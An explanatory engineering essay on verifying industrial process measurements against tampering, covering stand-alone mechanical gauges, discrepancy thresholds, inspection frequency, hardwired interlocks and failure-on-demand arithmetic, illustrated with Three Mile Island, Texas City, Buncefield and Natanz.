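A signal can be analog all the way to a needle and still not give an independent measurement. Suppose a technician connects a needle meter to the current loop from a water tank, and the transmitter's range is a software setting that can be changed over the plant network. If an attacker changes the range so that the current falls, the needle and the screen will both show too little water. Control Global's *If you can’t trust your measurements, you’re in trouble!* describes how such access can arise. Plants use asset management systems to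 look after their instruments, and in one that was badly implemented, a serial-to-Ethernet converter left the sensors fully exposed even when the management system was powered down.

A battery-powered digital pressure meter can pass if it has its own sensor, display and opening into the tank, and no radio, network cable or data port. Its microprocessor and software may have faults, but an attacker in the control system cannot reach them. If technicians later buy a model that they have to adjust with the plant's engineering laptop, the laptop goes on the list and the meter may no longer pass.

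### Some harder cases

A second display that takes its numbers from the same controller is independent of the first display, so it would expose an attacker who had edited only the control-room screen. But it is not out-of-band, and it cannot verify the level in the tank because it still relies on the controller.

A one-way link, or data diode, is hardware that carries data in only one direction, such as a fibre with a light source at one end and only a light detector at the other. A sensor that reports through such a link can pass the test because nobody at the receiving end can send it commands. But the link blocks only what is sent back along it, so the sensor still fails if a maintenance port connects it to the control network, or if the receiving display runs on a computer that the control system can alter. Like a backup cellular link, the one-way link must also take its data from a point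 before the controller.

Calibration can corrupt a gauge's readings even if the gauge shares no wiring with the controller. Suppose a technician adjusts a stand-alone gauge once a year, using correction values from a database that the control system can edit. If an attacker changes those values, the technician will enter the false correction at the next calibration. Maintenance records that an AI system can edit create the same risk.

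The battery thermostat has this weakness in a milder form. Lampe and colleagues require it to be set 10 degrees above the maximum temperature stored in the battery management system, and have contract staff check it against the current stored value during seasonal inspections. If the stored limit is 45°C, the thermostat trips at 55°C. If an attacker raises the limit to 65°C and nobody questions it, staff who follow the procedure will turn the thermostat up to 75°C. They could avoid this by taking the limit from the cell manufacturer's printed data sheet. The proposal is sound, but the list should include the stored limit and the people who copy it.

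The engineering website Instrumentation Tools reproduces a recommended practice in which independent data loggers tap the 4–20 mA loops, send their values over their own communication channel, and raise an alert when these values differ from the SCADA data. Such a logger shares the sensor and transmitter with the control system, but not the controller, the SCADA software or the screen. It therefore misses the same errors as a technician's meter on the loop, but it monitors the loop continuously. The practice assumes that an attacker does not manipulate all the sensors at once.

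Tapping the wires can find real problems. Control Global's *The unaddressed cyber frontier* reports on a large factory where, in 2022, the operators' displays showed normal performance while signals from the wires revealed failed sensors, misconfigured valves and badly running pumps. Nobody had attacked the plant, and the project was meant to improve productivity, which the hidden faults had reduced by 3 per cent.

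A sensor can be independent of the network and still be wrong, so a mismatch between them shows only that at least one is wrong. Control Global's *IEEE paper on process sensor monitoring* calls raw sensor data "ground truth" and concludes that if the network's data do not match, the network is wrong. Yet the same article reports that more than half of the process sensors at one plant were inoperable or out of calibration. A logger on those sensors' wires would have accurately recorded the faulty signals.

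### How much a second reading is worth

An invented example shows how much independence matters. Suppose a process is in a dangerous state on one occasion in 100. A channel that has not been tampered with gives a normal reading in 2 per cent of those dangerous states. There is a 10 per cent chance that someone has compromised the controller, in which case every reading that passes through it is normal.

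The example also makes some simplifying assumptions. A safe process always gives a normal reading, so there are no false alarms. Compromise is equally likely whether the process is safe or dangerous. Uncompromised channels miss dangers independently of one another, and the attacker cannot tamper with the out-of-band gauge.

Out of a million occasions, 10,000 are dangerous and 990,000 are safe. In 1,000 of the dangerous cases, the controller is compromised and the reading is normal. In the other 9,000, the controller is not compromised, and the channel misses the danger in 2 per cent, or 180. Normal readings therefore occur on 1,180 dangerous occasions and all 990,000 safe ones. The chance of danger after one normal reading is 1,180/991,180, or about 0.12 per cent.

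A second sensor on the same controller would catch all but about 4 of the 180 misses not caused by compromise, but none of the 1,000 cases of compromise, so the chance of danger would only fall to about 0.10 per cent. An out-of-band gauge would catch 98 per cent of both groups, leaving about 24 cases, a chance of about 0.002 per cent.

Because attackers often create the danger they hide, the last column of the table shows the results if half of all dangerous occasions, instead of a tenth, happen while the controller is compromised.

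| Normal readings so far | Dangerous occasions that look normal, per million | Chance of danger | Chance of danger if half of dangers occur under compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1% | 1% |
| One through the controller | 1,180 | 0.12% | 0.51% |
| Two through the controller | about 1,004 | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| One through the controller and one out-of-band | about 24 | 0.002% | 0.01% |

The general formula explains the pattern. If c is the chance that the controller is compromised during a danger, and m is the miss rate of an honest channel, then the share of dangers that look normal on n sensors through the same controller is

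c + (1 − c)mⁿ

Adding sensors shrinks only the second term, so the share never falls below c. Adding an out-of-band gauge multiplies the whole expression by m, which here makes it 50 times smaller.

The gain depends heavily on honest channels missing dangers independently. Suppose the gauge and the controller's sensor use the same opening into the tank, and half of each instrument's misses happen because the opening is plugged. About 111 dangerous occasions per million would then look normal on both, instead of 24, and the chance of danger would be about 0.011 per cent. That is nearly five times the chance with separate openings, but still only about a tenth of the chance with a second sensor on the same controller.

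### Independent of which adversary

No measurement can fully pass this test. Two gauges on the same tank share the weather and the building, the same technician usually services them, and they may come from the same factory. For the owner of a plant, it is enough that a named adversary, whose access the owner has written down, cannot falsify both the gauge and the controller's reading together.

An adversary abroad who has taken over the whole control network can rewrite every controller, screen and database but cannot enter the plant. A stand-alone gauge is independent of that adversary even if one technician maintains all the instruments, as long as the technician does not use the plant's computers to calibrate it. If the adversary is a bribed technician, the gauge offers little protection, and the owner needs a different person to calibrate and read it.

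Lampe and Gold ask engineers to consider an adversary who uses a maintenance contract to change a motor drive's settings. They suggest, among other things, a drive set by small physical switches instead of software, because a plant can control who gets to the switches. They concede that this is not foolproof. However, the adversary would need access to the room instead of to a software tool.

Researchers who study attack detection often define the attacker in this way. *Control Behavior Integrity for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) presents a monitor called SCADMAN and assumes that the attacker has compromised some of a plant's controllers but not all. If even one uncompromised controller is linked to the compromised ones through the physical process, its readings will conflict with theirs. SCADMAN cannot identify which controllers are compromised, but it can warn the operator,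 and it detected all of a large set of attacks that the researchers tried on SWaT, a water-treatment test bed. An attacker could still shift the process slowly within its safety limits without being noticed.

Whether a controller is likely to keep reporting correctly during an attack depends on what it shares with the others. If they all run the same software and one laptop can reprogram them all, an attacker who compromises one may well compromise the rest. The same applies to attack detectors. According to *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018), SWaT has one detection mechanism that runs inside the controllers and another that is independent of the other detectors. An attacker with full control of the controllers could presumably switch off the one inside them. MITRE's *Out-of-Band Communications Channel* (2019) recommends diverse systems and technologies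 to minimise common failure modes.

A critic quoted in Control Global's *Sensors and Sensibility* raises a more practical objection, that building a duplicate, "secure" sensor network would take resources from work more likely to improve security. This is probably right for a whole plant with thousands of sensors. It is much less persuasive for the few quantities that could destroy equipment or kill someone, where one stand-alone gauge may be enough to reveal what an attacker is hiding.

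The greater risk is that the owner names the wrong adversary. Natanz was cut off from the internet, but its attackers did not need a connection. A list can also go out of date. A stand-alone meter may pass the test for years, until someone connects it to the control network with a wireless module to avoid walking to the tank every day.

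## Physical gauges and how they are read

A purely mechanical gauge has no parts that can connect to a network. The process itself moves the pointer, and a person reads the pointer's position against a printed scale. An attacker in the control system cannot falsify the reading, but the gauge can become useless if it is dirty or worn, or if no one is there to read it.

### How the instruments work

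Most dial pressure gauges contain a Bourdon tube, a thin-walled metal tube with a flattened cross-section, bent into an arc of 270 to 300 degrees. *Pressure Detectors*, part of a US Department of Energy training handbook, explains that pressure inside the tube pushes the flat sides outwards, so the tube becomes rounder and straightens slightly. One end is fixed, and a linkage turns the small movement of the other end into the swing of a pointer.

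Some pumps deliver pressure in pulses that shake a gauge's pointer too much to read. The U.S. Navy's *Measurement and Pressure Control Devices* (2015) describes the usual remedy, a snubber, which is a narrow orifice that slows the flow into the gauge. A clogged snubber can leave the gauge showing an old pressure, as can happen with a water tank's sensor when sediment blocks its port.

An ordinary Bourdon gauge measures the difference between the process pressure and the pressure of the surrounding air. This works for a water main but not for the near vacuum at Natanz, because weather can change atmospheric pressure by 20 torr or more, as much as the normal gas pressure at the rotor wall. A gauge there would have needed a sealed vacuum as its reference.

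A sight glass is a vertical glass tube or window connected to a tank near the top and bottom. The liquid in the glass settles at the same level as the liquid in the tank only if both have the same density. If the liquid in the glass is cooler, it is denser, so a shorter column balances the hot liquid in the tank and the glass reads low. A float largely avoids this error because it rides on the surface of the liquid in the tank, and a wire over a pulley can carry its movement to a pointer outside.

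A bimetal thermometer contains a strip of two fused metals. One expands more than the other when heated, so the strip bends. If the strip is wound into a coil, it turns a pointer. Where the dial must be some distance away, the Navy uses a fluid-filled bulb that drives a Bourdon tube at the dial through a thin connecting tube. The connecting tube can be up to 125 feet (38 metres) long, so a dial near the control room can show a temperature inside the plant without wiring.

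In a mechanical tachometer, a rotating shaft spins small weights, which move outwards against a spring and turn a pointer. The instrument needs a mechanical connection to the machine, which rules it out for a rotor sealed in a vacuum casing. A vibrating-reed meter can work from the electrical supply instead. It has a row of steel strips tuned to different frequencies, and the strip whose frequency matches the supply's shakes visibly.

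In one common type of vibration switch, a magnet holds a weighted arm in place. Shaking above a set strength throws the arm free, and the arm moves an electrical contact that stays in its new position until someone resets it. In *Giving Low-Tech, Industrial-Grade Cyber Defense Its Due*, Buntz (2018) asked Andy Bochman of Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, whether hardwired vibration sensors could have at least partly thwarted Stuxnet, and Bochman agreed that they could.

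This is plausible for the rotor-speed attack, which may have taken the rotors through their resonances. But a vibration switch responds only once a machine is shaking, by which time the rotor may already be damaged. The plant's own vibration sensors also kept working during that attack, so the main gain from separate switches would have been a record outside the controllers. If dozens of switches had tripped within the same few minutes, the engineers would have found it hard to blame bad bearings.

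The errors below are rough figures for ordinary industrial models in good repair.

| Instrument | Typical error | Main limits | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourdon-tube gauge | 1–2% of span | Clogging, pulsation, damage from excess pressure | Compare with a test gauge on the same pipe |
| Sight glass | About 1 cm, plus any density error | Dirt; covers only the height between its two connections | Clean the glass and flush the connections |
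| Float and pointer | One to a few cm | Sticks, or leaks and sinks | Change the real level and watch the pointer |
| Bimetal thermometer | 1–2% of span | Slow to respond | Compare in a bath of known temperature |
| Mechanical tachometer | About 1% of span | Needs a link to the shaft; wears | Compare at a known speed |
| Vibration switch | 5–10% of its setting | Shows only that vibration passed one level | Shake it at a known strength |

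Mechanical parts drift even when nobody touches them. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety and Safety/Relief Valve Reliability*, most of the main types of safety valve at US nuclear plants did not stay within 1 per cent of their set opening pressure, and many were more than 3 per cent off.

### When two readings disagree

Two accurate instruments seldom agree exactly, so a plant needs a rule for how large a difference matters. In the Navy's text, sailors compare a suspect electrical thermometer with the mechanical one beside the machine. The faults it describes are easy to spot, such as a reading of zero or one at the very top of the range. A false but plausible reading calls for a numerical threshold. The usual discrepancy check is to act when

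|x₁ − x₂| > k√(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two readings, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of their errors, and k sets how large a difference the rule tolerates. The formula adds the squares of the errors because independent errors partly cancel. If the water tank's transmitter has an error of 0.5 per cent of span and a dial gauge has an error of 2 per cent, the combined error is the square root of 0.25 + 4, or 2.06 per cent. With k = 3, the threshold is about 6.2 per cent of span, which is 62 centimetres on a 10-metre tank.

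If the errors follow a bell curve, two sound instruments will differ by more than this threshold about once in 370 comparisons. With three readings a day, each gauge will produce roughly three false alarms a year. Setting k to 2 would lower the threshold to 4 per cent but raise the number of false alarms to about 50 a year, and staff would soon ignore them. In practice, a gauge that reads slightly high today will probably do so tomorrow, so most false alarms will come from a few gauges that need recalibration.

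If an attacker falsifies the reading on the screen by 4 per cent of span, or 40 centimetres, the check will catch it only about one time in seven. If the error is 10 per cent, the check will catch it 97 per cent of the time. A better transmitter would hardly help, because even a perfect one would leave the threshold at 6 per cent. A dial gauge with an error of 0.5 per cent would cut the threshold to about 2 per cent.

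Staff can improve the check at no cost by writing down the difference between the gauge and the screen each time instead of ticking a box. If the gauge has read 1 per cent above the screen for months and suddenly reads 5 per cent above it, something has changed, even though the difference is still some way below the threshold. An attacker could still avoid detection by increasing the false offset very slowly.

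Whether an undetected error matters depends on the safety margin. If the tank becomes dangerous at 9.5 metres, the operators should treat about 8.9 metres on the screen as the limit, because the check may miss an error of 60 centimetres. The attacks on Natanz involved much larger errors. On a frequency meter with a span of 2,000 Hz and an error of 2 per cent, the overspeed would have differed from the normal reading by about 17 per cent of span. The check would catch a slowdown of only 150 Hz, or 7.5 per cent of span, about three times in four.

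### How often someone has to look

A gauge reveals a short episode only if someone reads it during the episode. If staff read it at regular intervals of T, and an episode of length d, shorter than T, starts at a time unrelated to their rounds, the chance that a reading falls within the episode is d/T. With rounds every eight hours (T = 480 minutes), staff would have a 15/480, or about 3 per cent, chance of seeing a 15-minute episode like the Natanz overspeed, and about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a 50-minute one. The two-hour overpressure attack would have had only a 25 per cent chance of coinciding with a reading.

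Operators are more likely to notice an attack that repeats. With a fast and a slow episode every 54 days or so, the chance of seeing at least one within a year is about 60 per cent, but by then many rotors may have broken. The calculation assumes that the attacker does not know the schedule of rounds. An attacker who can read the shift log could start each episode just after a round and finish before the next, unless the times of the rounds vary.

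To be sure of seeing a 15-minute episode, someone would have to read the gauge every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. If each reading takes five minutes including the walk, that is eight hours of work a day for one gauge, compared with 15 minutes for three readings a day.

A second pointer that retains the maximum is much cheaper. The main pointer pushes it up the scale and leaves it at the highest value reached, until someone records the value and resets the pointer. An inspection round every eight hours will then catch every overspeed large enough to stand out, on average about four hours after it happens. The person reading the gauge should compare the retained value with the highest value that the control system logged over the same period. Detecting the slow episode at Natanz would have required another pointer that retained the minimum.

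A chart recorder shows when a peak happened and how long it lasted, which a retained maximum does not. The Navy describes a simple one, a bimetal thermometer with a pen on its pointer that marks a revolving chart. On a chart that turns once a day, a 15-minute episode makes a mark about 6.5 millimetres wide at 10 centimetres from the centre. On a seven-day chart, the mark is less than a millimetre wide, and a reader could easily mistake it for a blot. The recorder needs its own clockwork or battery, and someone has to read the chart.

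Where even a few hours' delay is too long, a pressure switch can sound a local alarm. Pressure squeezes a small metal bellows against a spring, and at the set pressure this movement closes an electrical contact. The alarm alone means no one has to keep watch, but the switch can also stop the pump.

### A light that showed a command

Operators have misread their plants without any attacker being involved. On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the indicator light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators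 believed that the valve had closed.

The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of water escaped, over a third of the coolant. Steam forming in the reactor pushed water into the tank whose level the operators were watching, so the level rose as the reactor lost water. To avoid overfilling the system, they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The commission concluded that if the operators had left the supply alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open. The metal cladding failed on around 90 per cent of the fuel rods, and the estimated cost was at least $1 billion.

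The same valve had stuck open about a year earlier, and the plant had installed the light in response. It showed the state of the electrical circuit, but the operators needed to know whether the valve had moved.

The operators had evidence that did not depend on the light. The drain pipe below the valve was hot, and one emergency procedure treated 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. The shift supervisor remembered readings of about 230°F, and recorded temperatures reached 285°F. But a leaking valve had kept the pipe near 200°F in normal operation, so the crew was used to high readings, and the supervisor attributed the extra heat to the valve's brief opening. A temperature chart could have tested this explanation, because the pipe would have cooled if the valve had closed again. Eleven minutes into the accident, an alarm also signalled high water in the reactor building's sump, but more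 than 100 alarms went off in the early stages and the operators missed its significance.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements* records that, after the accident, US regulators required relief and safety valves to have position indication in the control room. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, lists the lack of such an indicator among the accident's root causes and says the command to close was an inadequate proxy for the valve's position. A pointer fixed to the valve stem shows the actual position, which matters even more under attack. At Natanz, the legitimate program's commands never reached the valves, so a display of those commands would have been false.

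### A level that fell as the tower filled

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) traced it to a 52-metre distillation tower that operators had overfilled during a start-up. They pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours while almost none flowed out. The liquid overflowed at the top, escaped from a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited.

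The tower's level transmitter covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom. Its sensing element was a displacer, a body that hangs in the liquid and seems lighter as the liquid rises around it. The upward force is

F = ρgV

where ρ is the density of the liquid, g the acceleration of gravity and V the submerged volume. Once the liquid covers the displacer, V cannot increase any further, and the force depends only on density. The calibration assumed a liquid 0.8 times as dense as water. The instrument's data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower handled a different liquid. The actual liquid was much lighter, and at the 300°F (149°C) it reached in the base of the tower its relative density was only about 0.55. As it warmed, the reading fell although the tower was filling.

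The day shift's control-room operator expected the level to drop as the tower heated up, so the false reading looked right. The tower also had a separate hardwired alarm, set at about 2.4 metres. It should have sounded during the night, when the previous shift filled the tower well past that height, but worn and misaligned parts had jammed it, and nobody noticed. The operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had fallen.

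Someone could have settled the question by reading a sight glass, but dark residue had made it unreadable for years. The operator knew this and did not ask anyone to check it. The table shows what a clean glass might have revealed. The last column is calculated on the assumption that the glass covered the same span as the transmitter, in which case it would have been full.

| Time | Level on screen | Actual level | Gap between the screen and a full sight glass |
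|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (2.6 m) | 20 m | 7% of span |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (2.6 m) | 30 m | 12% |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (2.4 m) | 43 m | 20% |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (2.4 m) | 48 m | 22% |

With a threshold of 6 per cent, the discrepancy check would have required action at 11:16, about two hours before the explosion at 1:20. Operators at the unit routinely filled the tower past the top of the transmitter's range during start-ups, so a full glass alone might not have worried the crew. But they would have found it much harder to explain why the glass stayed full while the screen showed a falling level.

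The transmitter, the alarm and the glass had different faults, but these were partly linked. Technicians used isolation valves to shut the instruments off from the tower, and leaks in those valves had delayed repairs to the transmitter and the alarm, and probably the cleaning of the glass. Technicians also needed a readable glass to calibrate the transmitter properly. BP replaced the valves for the transmitter and the glass shortly before the start-up, but its supervisors decided there was too little time to repair the transmitter, and nobody cleaned the glass.

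### Neglected gauges and invented rounds

Texas City is good evidence for the most common objection to physical gauges, that plants fail to maintain them. A similar failure occurred nine months later, when operators at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled another tower after a newly installed level transmitter failed. Pressure indicators that could have warned them were also out of order.

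Neglect of gauges is easier to prevent if it has an immediate consequence. The Chemical Safety Board cites the distillation expert Henry Kister, who advises against starting up a tower without a reliable level reading. A plant could apply the same rule to its few critical gauges and stop production when a gauge glass is unreadable until someone cleans it.

Tests have to exercise the whole instrument. At Texas City, technicians tested the high-level alarm on the vent system's drum every six months, commonly by pushing its float up with a rod. The alarm passed, but the float had a hole and probably would not have risen with the liquid. Raising the liquid level, as the manufacturer recommended, would have revealed the fault.

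Another objection is that people skip checks and record them as done. Before the Texas City start-up, a supervisor told technicians that there was no time to finish checking the alarms, then initialled the procedure as if the checks were complete. A trainee, on a supervisor's instructions, signed off two other steps that nobody had properly carried out.

Someone who skips a gauge reading will probably copy the number from the screen. A supervisor can spot this in the log, because a gauge with a 2 per cent error should not match the screen to the last digit for weeks. The supervisor can also ask operators to record something the screen does not show, such as the position of the maximum pointer before they reset it, and could occasionally move that pointer by hand to see whether the next log entry reflects the change. These checks would not stop a determined liar, but they make it harder to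 invent a reading than to take one.

A correct gauge reading does no good if operators trust the screen instead. At Three Mile Island the crew had an explanation for the hot pipe, and at Natanz the staff would probably have blamed a new meter. It helps to decide in advance how to respond when the readings disagree. For the water tank, the rule might be to stop filling whenever they differ by more than 6 per cent and to resume only after someone has taken a third measurement. The Department of Energy suggests two suitable methods for pressure: fitting a precision gauge at a convenient point, or measuring the electrical signal at the detector and comparing it with the calibration curve. The precision gauge is better if the sensor is in doubt.

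The most serious objection is the labour required. Three five-minute readings a day take about 90 hours a year for one gauge, so reading ten gauges on separate walks would take roughly half of a full-time job. A single round covering all ten would take much less time, but no plant could check thousands of sensors this way.

Overworked crews may invent more readings if they are given more rounds. BP estimated that the Texas City control-room operator's three units needed 10.5 hours of attention in a 12-hour shift during normal running, and a start-up added to that work. The operator had also worked 29 days in a row. BP and the refinery's previous owner had cut staff for years, yet in 2004 the site's managers chose to rely more on people and procedures than on new equipment.

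It makes more sense to install few gauges, fit them with maximum pointers and local alarms, and give someone enough time to read them. Even then, some processes can become dangerous before anyone reaches the gauge, so a gauge that someone has to read is not enough for quantities that can kill within minutes. The Chemical Safety Board reproduces an industry ranking that rates operating procedures as less reliable than automatic shutdown systems, because people have to make the right decision in time, possibly when tired or under stress.

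## Hardwired interlocks and safety systems

Some dangers develop too fast for a person with a gauge. Suppose a steam turbine drives a generator, and a fault disconnects the generator from the grid. Nothing now resists the steam, so the turbine's full power goes into speeding up the shaft. The energy of a spinning shaft rises with the square of its speed, which gives

(ω/ω₀)² = 1 + t/H

where ω₀ is the normal speed, ω the speed after t seconds, and H the time the turbine would need at full power to supply the energy already stored in the rotation. If H is 5 seconds, a typical value for a large machine, the shaft passes 110 per cent of its normal speed after about one second. After about 2.2 seconds it passes 120 per cent, roughly the speed at which manufacturers test rotors. Designers usually allow an operator at least ten minutes to notice an alarm, work out what is wrong and respond.

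An interlock acts without waiting for anyone. The interlocks least exposed to tampering take both their signal and their energy from the process itself.

### Relief valves, bursting discs and overspeed bolts

In a relief valve, a spring presses a disc onto an opening in the vessel or pipe. The fluid pushes back with a force equal to its pressure times the area of the opening. If the area is 10 square centimetres and the spring pushes with 1,000 newtons, the valve opens at 1,000 kPa, about ten times atmospheric pressure. To change that pressure, someone has to adjust the valve with a spanner.

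The valve also has to release fluid fast enough to keep the pressure within safe limits. Designers size it for particular accidents, such as a fire under the vessel or a blocked outlet, so an attacker who opened several feed valves at once might exceed its capacity. The released fluid has to go somewhere safe, which did not happen at Texas City. The valve can also stick open, as one did at Three Mile Island.

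At Natanz, programmable pressure controllers operated the exhaust valves. A spring-loaded valve opening into the dump system would have had no calibration for malware to change. It would have been awkward to build, though, because it would have had to seal tightly in a near vacuum and open at a pressure difference of perhaps 100 torr (13 kPa).

A bursting disc is a thin metal dome that tears open at a set pressure, roughly

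p = 2σt/r

where σ is the strength of the metal, t its thickness and r the radius of the dome. A disc 0.1 millimetres thick, with a strength of 500 megapascals and a radius of 50 millimetres, bursts at about 2,000 kPa. It opens within milliseconds and has no moving parts to jam. But it cannot close again, and nobody can test it without destroying it, so manufacturers burst samples from the same batch instead.

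Engineers often fit a rupture disc under a relief valve to keep corrosive fluid away from it. If the disc develops a pinhole, pressure builds up between the disc and the valve. The disc then bursts only when the pressure below it exceeds its rating plus the trapped pressure, which may be too late to protect the vessel. Someone can detect the leak by reading a simple gauge connected to that space.

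The traditional protection for a turbine is a bolt that sits in a hole across the shaft, with its centre of mass slightly off the axis. A spring holds it in, and rotation pulls it outwards with a force of

F = mrω²

where m is the bolt's mass and r the distance from its centre of mass to the axis. At 110 per cent of normal speed the pull is 21 per cent stronger and overcomes the spring. As the bolt moves out, r increases and so does the force, so it snaps out instead of creeping. It strikes a lever, which releases a latch, and a spring slams the steam valve shut. Old oil can gum up the bolt, and the only complete test is to overspeed the turbine on purpose, which strains the rotor.

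Such a bolt would not have suited the sealed rotors at Natanz. A relay that responds to the motor's supply frequency could have cut the power instead, but a trip helps only if the process has a safe state to go to, and the rotors would have coasted down through their resonances.

### A circuit that trips when it loses power

Engineers use relays where a purely mechanical device cannot do the job. A relay is a switch operated by an electromagnet. While current flows in the coil, the magnet holds a contact closed, and when the current stops, a spring opens it. Most safety circuits use relays in an arrangement called de-energise to trip, in which loss of power brings the plant to its safe state.

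The 10-metre water tank can have such a circuit. A float switch sits at 9.5 metres, and compressed air holds the inlet valve open against a strong spring. Normally, current flows through the float switch to the relay coil, and the relay's contact powers a solenoid valve, a small electrically operated valve that keeps the air on.

When the water reaches 9.5 metres, it lifts the float and opens the float switch. This cuts the current to the relay coil, so the relay contact opens and cuts power to the solenoid valve. A spring then moves the solenoid valve to vent the air that holds the inlet valve open, and the inlet valve closes. If the tank has an area of 50 square metres and takes in 360 cubic metres an hour, the level rises by 2 millimetres a second. A valve that takes 20 seconds to close lets in another 4 centimetres of water. If the inflow continued, an operator would have about four minutes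 before the tank overflowed.

A person has to press a reset button to reopen the valve, so filling does not restart as soon as the water drops. A broken wire, a blown fuse or a power cut also closes the valve. Other faults leave it open, as the table shows.

| Part | Fault that closes the inlet needlessly | Fault that leaves it open when the tank is full |
|---|---|---|
| Float switch | Waves or vibration open the contact | The float leaks and sinks, or the contact welds shut |
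| Cable | A wire breaks | The two wires touch each other |
| Relay | The coil burns out | The contact welds shut |
| Solenoid valve | Its power supply fails | It sticks, or dirt blocks the vent |
| Inlet valve | The air supply leaks | The stem jams |

The faults in the last column give no sign until someone tests the circuit or the tank fills. Technicians can also create one deliberately by connecting a short wire across the float switch to keep the inlet open during maintenance. If they forget to remove the wire, the switch can't close the inlet when the tank is full.

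No message on the plant's network can alter this circuit. But if a designer connects the float switch to the controller and lets the program operate the relay, perhaps to save a cable, an attacker who has compromised the controller can hold the valve open. All the original parts are still there, and the system looks the same from the tank.

### The padlock at Buncefield

The Buncefield fuel depot, north-west of London, had an automatic trip on its tanks. *Buncefield*, an account by the Competent Authority, the British safety and environmental regulators, explains why the trip did not work on the night of 10 December 2005. Tank 912 could hold 6 million litres of petrol. Its automatic gauge had three alarms, all of which relied on the gauge's reading. An independent switch higher in the tank was supposed to close the valves on the incoming pipelines and sound another alarm.

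Petrol began to flow into Tank 912 at 6:50 p.m. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck, and the screen showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. The pipeline was delivering about 550 cubic metres an hour before a late increase to 900. If nobody was drawing petrol off, the tank took in roughly another 1,400 cubic metres, nearly a quarter of its capacity, before it overflowed at 5:37 a.m. The stuck reading was below all three alarm limits, so none of the alarms sounded. The supervisors normally relied on those alarms to control filling, and the tank's window was at or near the back of a stack of windows on the only screen.

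The petrol formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 6:01, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion and fire injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days.

When the tank's floating lid rose far enough, it would lift a weight that hung from the switch. The weight would raise a magnet, which would operate a contact. Technicians could lift a lever on the switch to test the contact without raising the lid. They were then supposed to padlock the lever in the horizontal position.

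The manufacturer also sold the switch for detecting low levels, and technicians tested it in that role by lowering the lever. When the switch was used to detect high levels, lowering the lever disabled it. Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch, apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and did not fit one. Without it, the lever could be left in the low position or fall into it after a test, disabling a circuit that the test had just shown to work.

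The gauge and the switch had separate sensing elements, and the switch did not need the control-room screen, so they were physically independent by the standards of the earlier sections. But the same contractor looked after both, and the depot kept poor records of faults in either. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and the operations manager did not know how often this happened. One supervisor had asked for a backup switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable. As the Competent Authority points out, the bad gauge made the depot depend more on a switch that staff frequently left inoperable.

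The screen also had a red emergency stop button, which several supervisors believed would close the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it. To stop the pipeline that was filling Tank 912, the supervisors would have had to telephone another terminal or use a manual call point on the neighbouring site.

The gauging system might have detected its own fault. The Competent Authority reports that later versions could raise an alarm if the measured level did not match the filling data. According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, the depot already had a function of this kind, but apparently nobody had set it up correctly for Tank 912. Either way, closing the valves automatically would have been better than another alarm. The Competent Authority also concludes that overfill protection should be separate from normal monitoring and should not depend on operators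 responding to alarms.

The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal. This is a better fix than a reminder about padlocks, because it removes a position that a high-level switch never needed.

### How often a trip fails when the plant needs it

A safety instrumented system (SIS) protects a whole plant as the float circuit protects the tank. Its logic may consist of relays, but large modern plants usually use a programmable safety controller. Automation World's *Cybersecurity Guidance for Industrial Safety Systems* (2017) describes an SIS as one of several layers of protection, alongside the ordinary control system's alarms and interlocks, and non-electrical devices such as relief valves.

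IEC 61511 is the main international standard for these systems in the process industries. It requires the owner to identify the hazards, decide how far to reduce each risk, and give each safety function a target called a safety integrity level. A level 1 function may fail once in every 10 to 100 times it is needed, a level 2 function once in every 100 to 1,000, and each further level is ten times stricter. The standard also covers testing, maintenance and design changes, which matter at least as much as the choice of equipment.

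The number behind these levels is the average probability of failure on demand. A safety device spends most of its life waiting, so a fault can stay hidden until the next test. If hidden dangerous faults occur at a constant rate λ, the chance that the device has failed by time t after a test is about λt. The chance grows from zero just after the test to λT just before the next one, where T is the interval between tests. The average is

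PFD ≈ λT/2

With λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and one test a year (T = 8,760 hours), this gives 0.0088, so the device fails roughly one of every 114 times it is needed. If the plant needs it once every ten years, an unprotected event would occur about once in 1,100 years.

The formula applies to each part of the trip, and the results add up. If the float switch and the inlet valve each have a PFD of 0.009, the whole trip has a PFD of at least 0.018, so it falls from level 2 to level 1. The average PFD also rises in proportion to the time between tests, reaching 0.044 for a single device that goes five years without one.

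A second device helps, but shared faults limit the benefit. If either of two float switches can close the valve and their faults are independent, the average chance that both have failed is (λT)²/3, or about 0.0001. But if 5 per cent of faults affect both switches, perhaps because the same technician set them wrongly, those faults add 0.0004. Shared faults then make up most of the total, as they did for redundant sensors.

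Buncefield exposes another weakness, since the formula assumes that a test leaves the device in working order. If technicians leave it disabled after a fraction h of tests, then

PFD ≈ λT/2 + h

With h at one test in 50, the total is about 0.029, of which 0.02 comes from the testing and 0.009 from the hardware. Monthly tests would cut the hardware's share to 0.0007 but leave the testing share unchanged. Having a second person check the lever would help more than extra tests.

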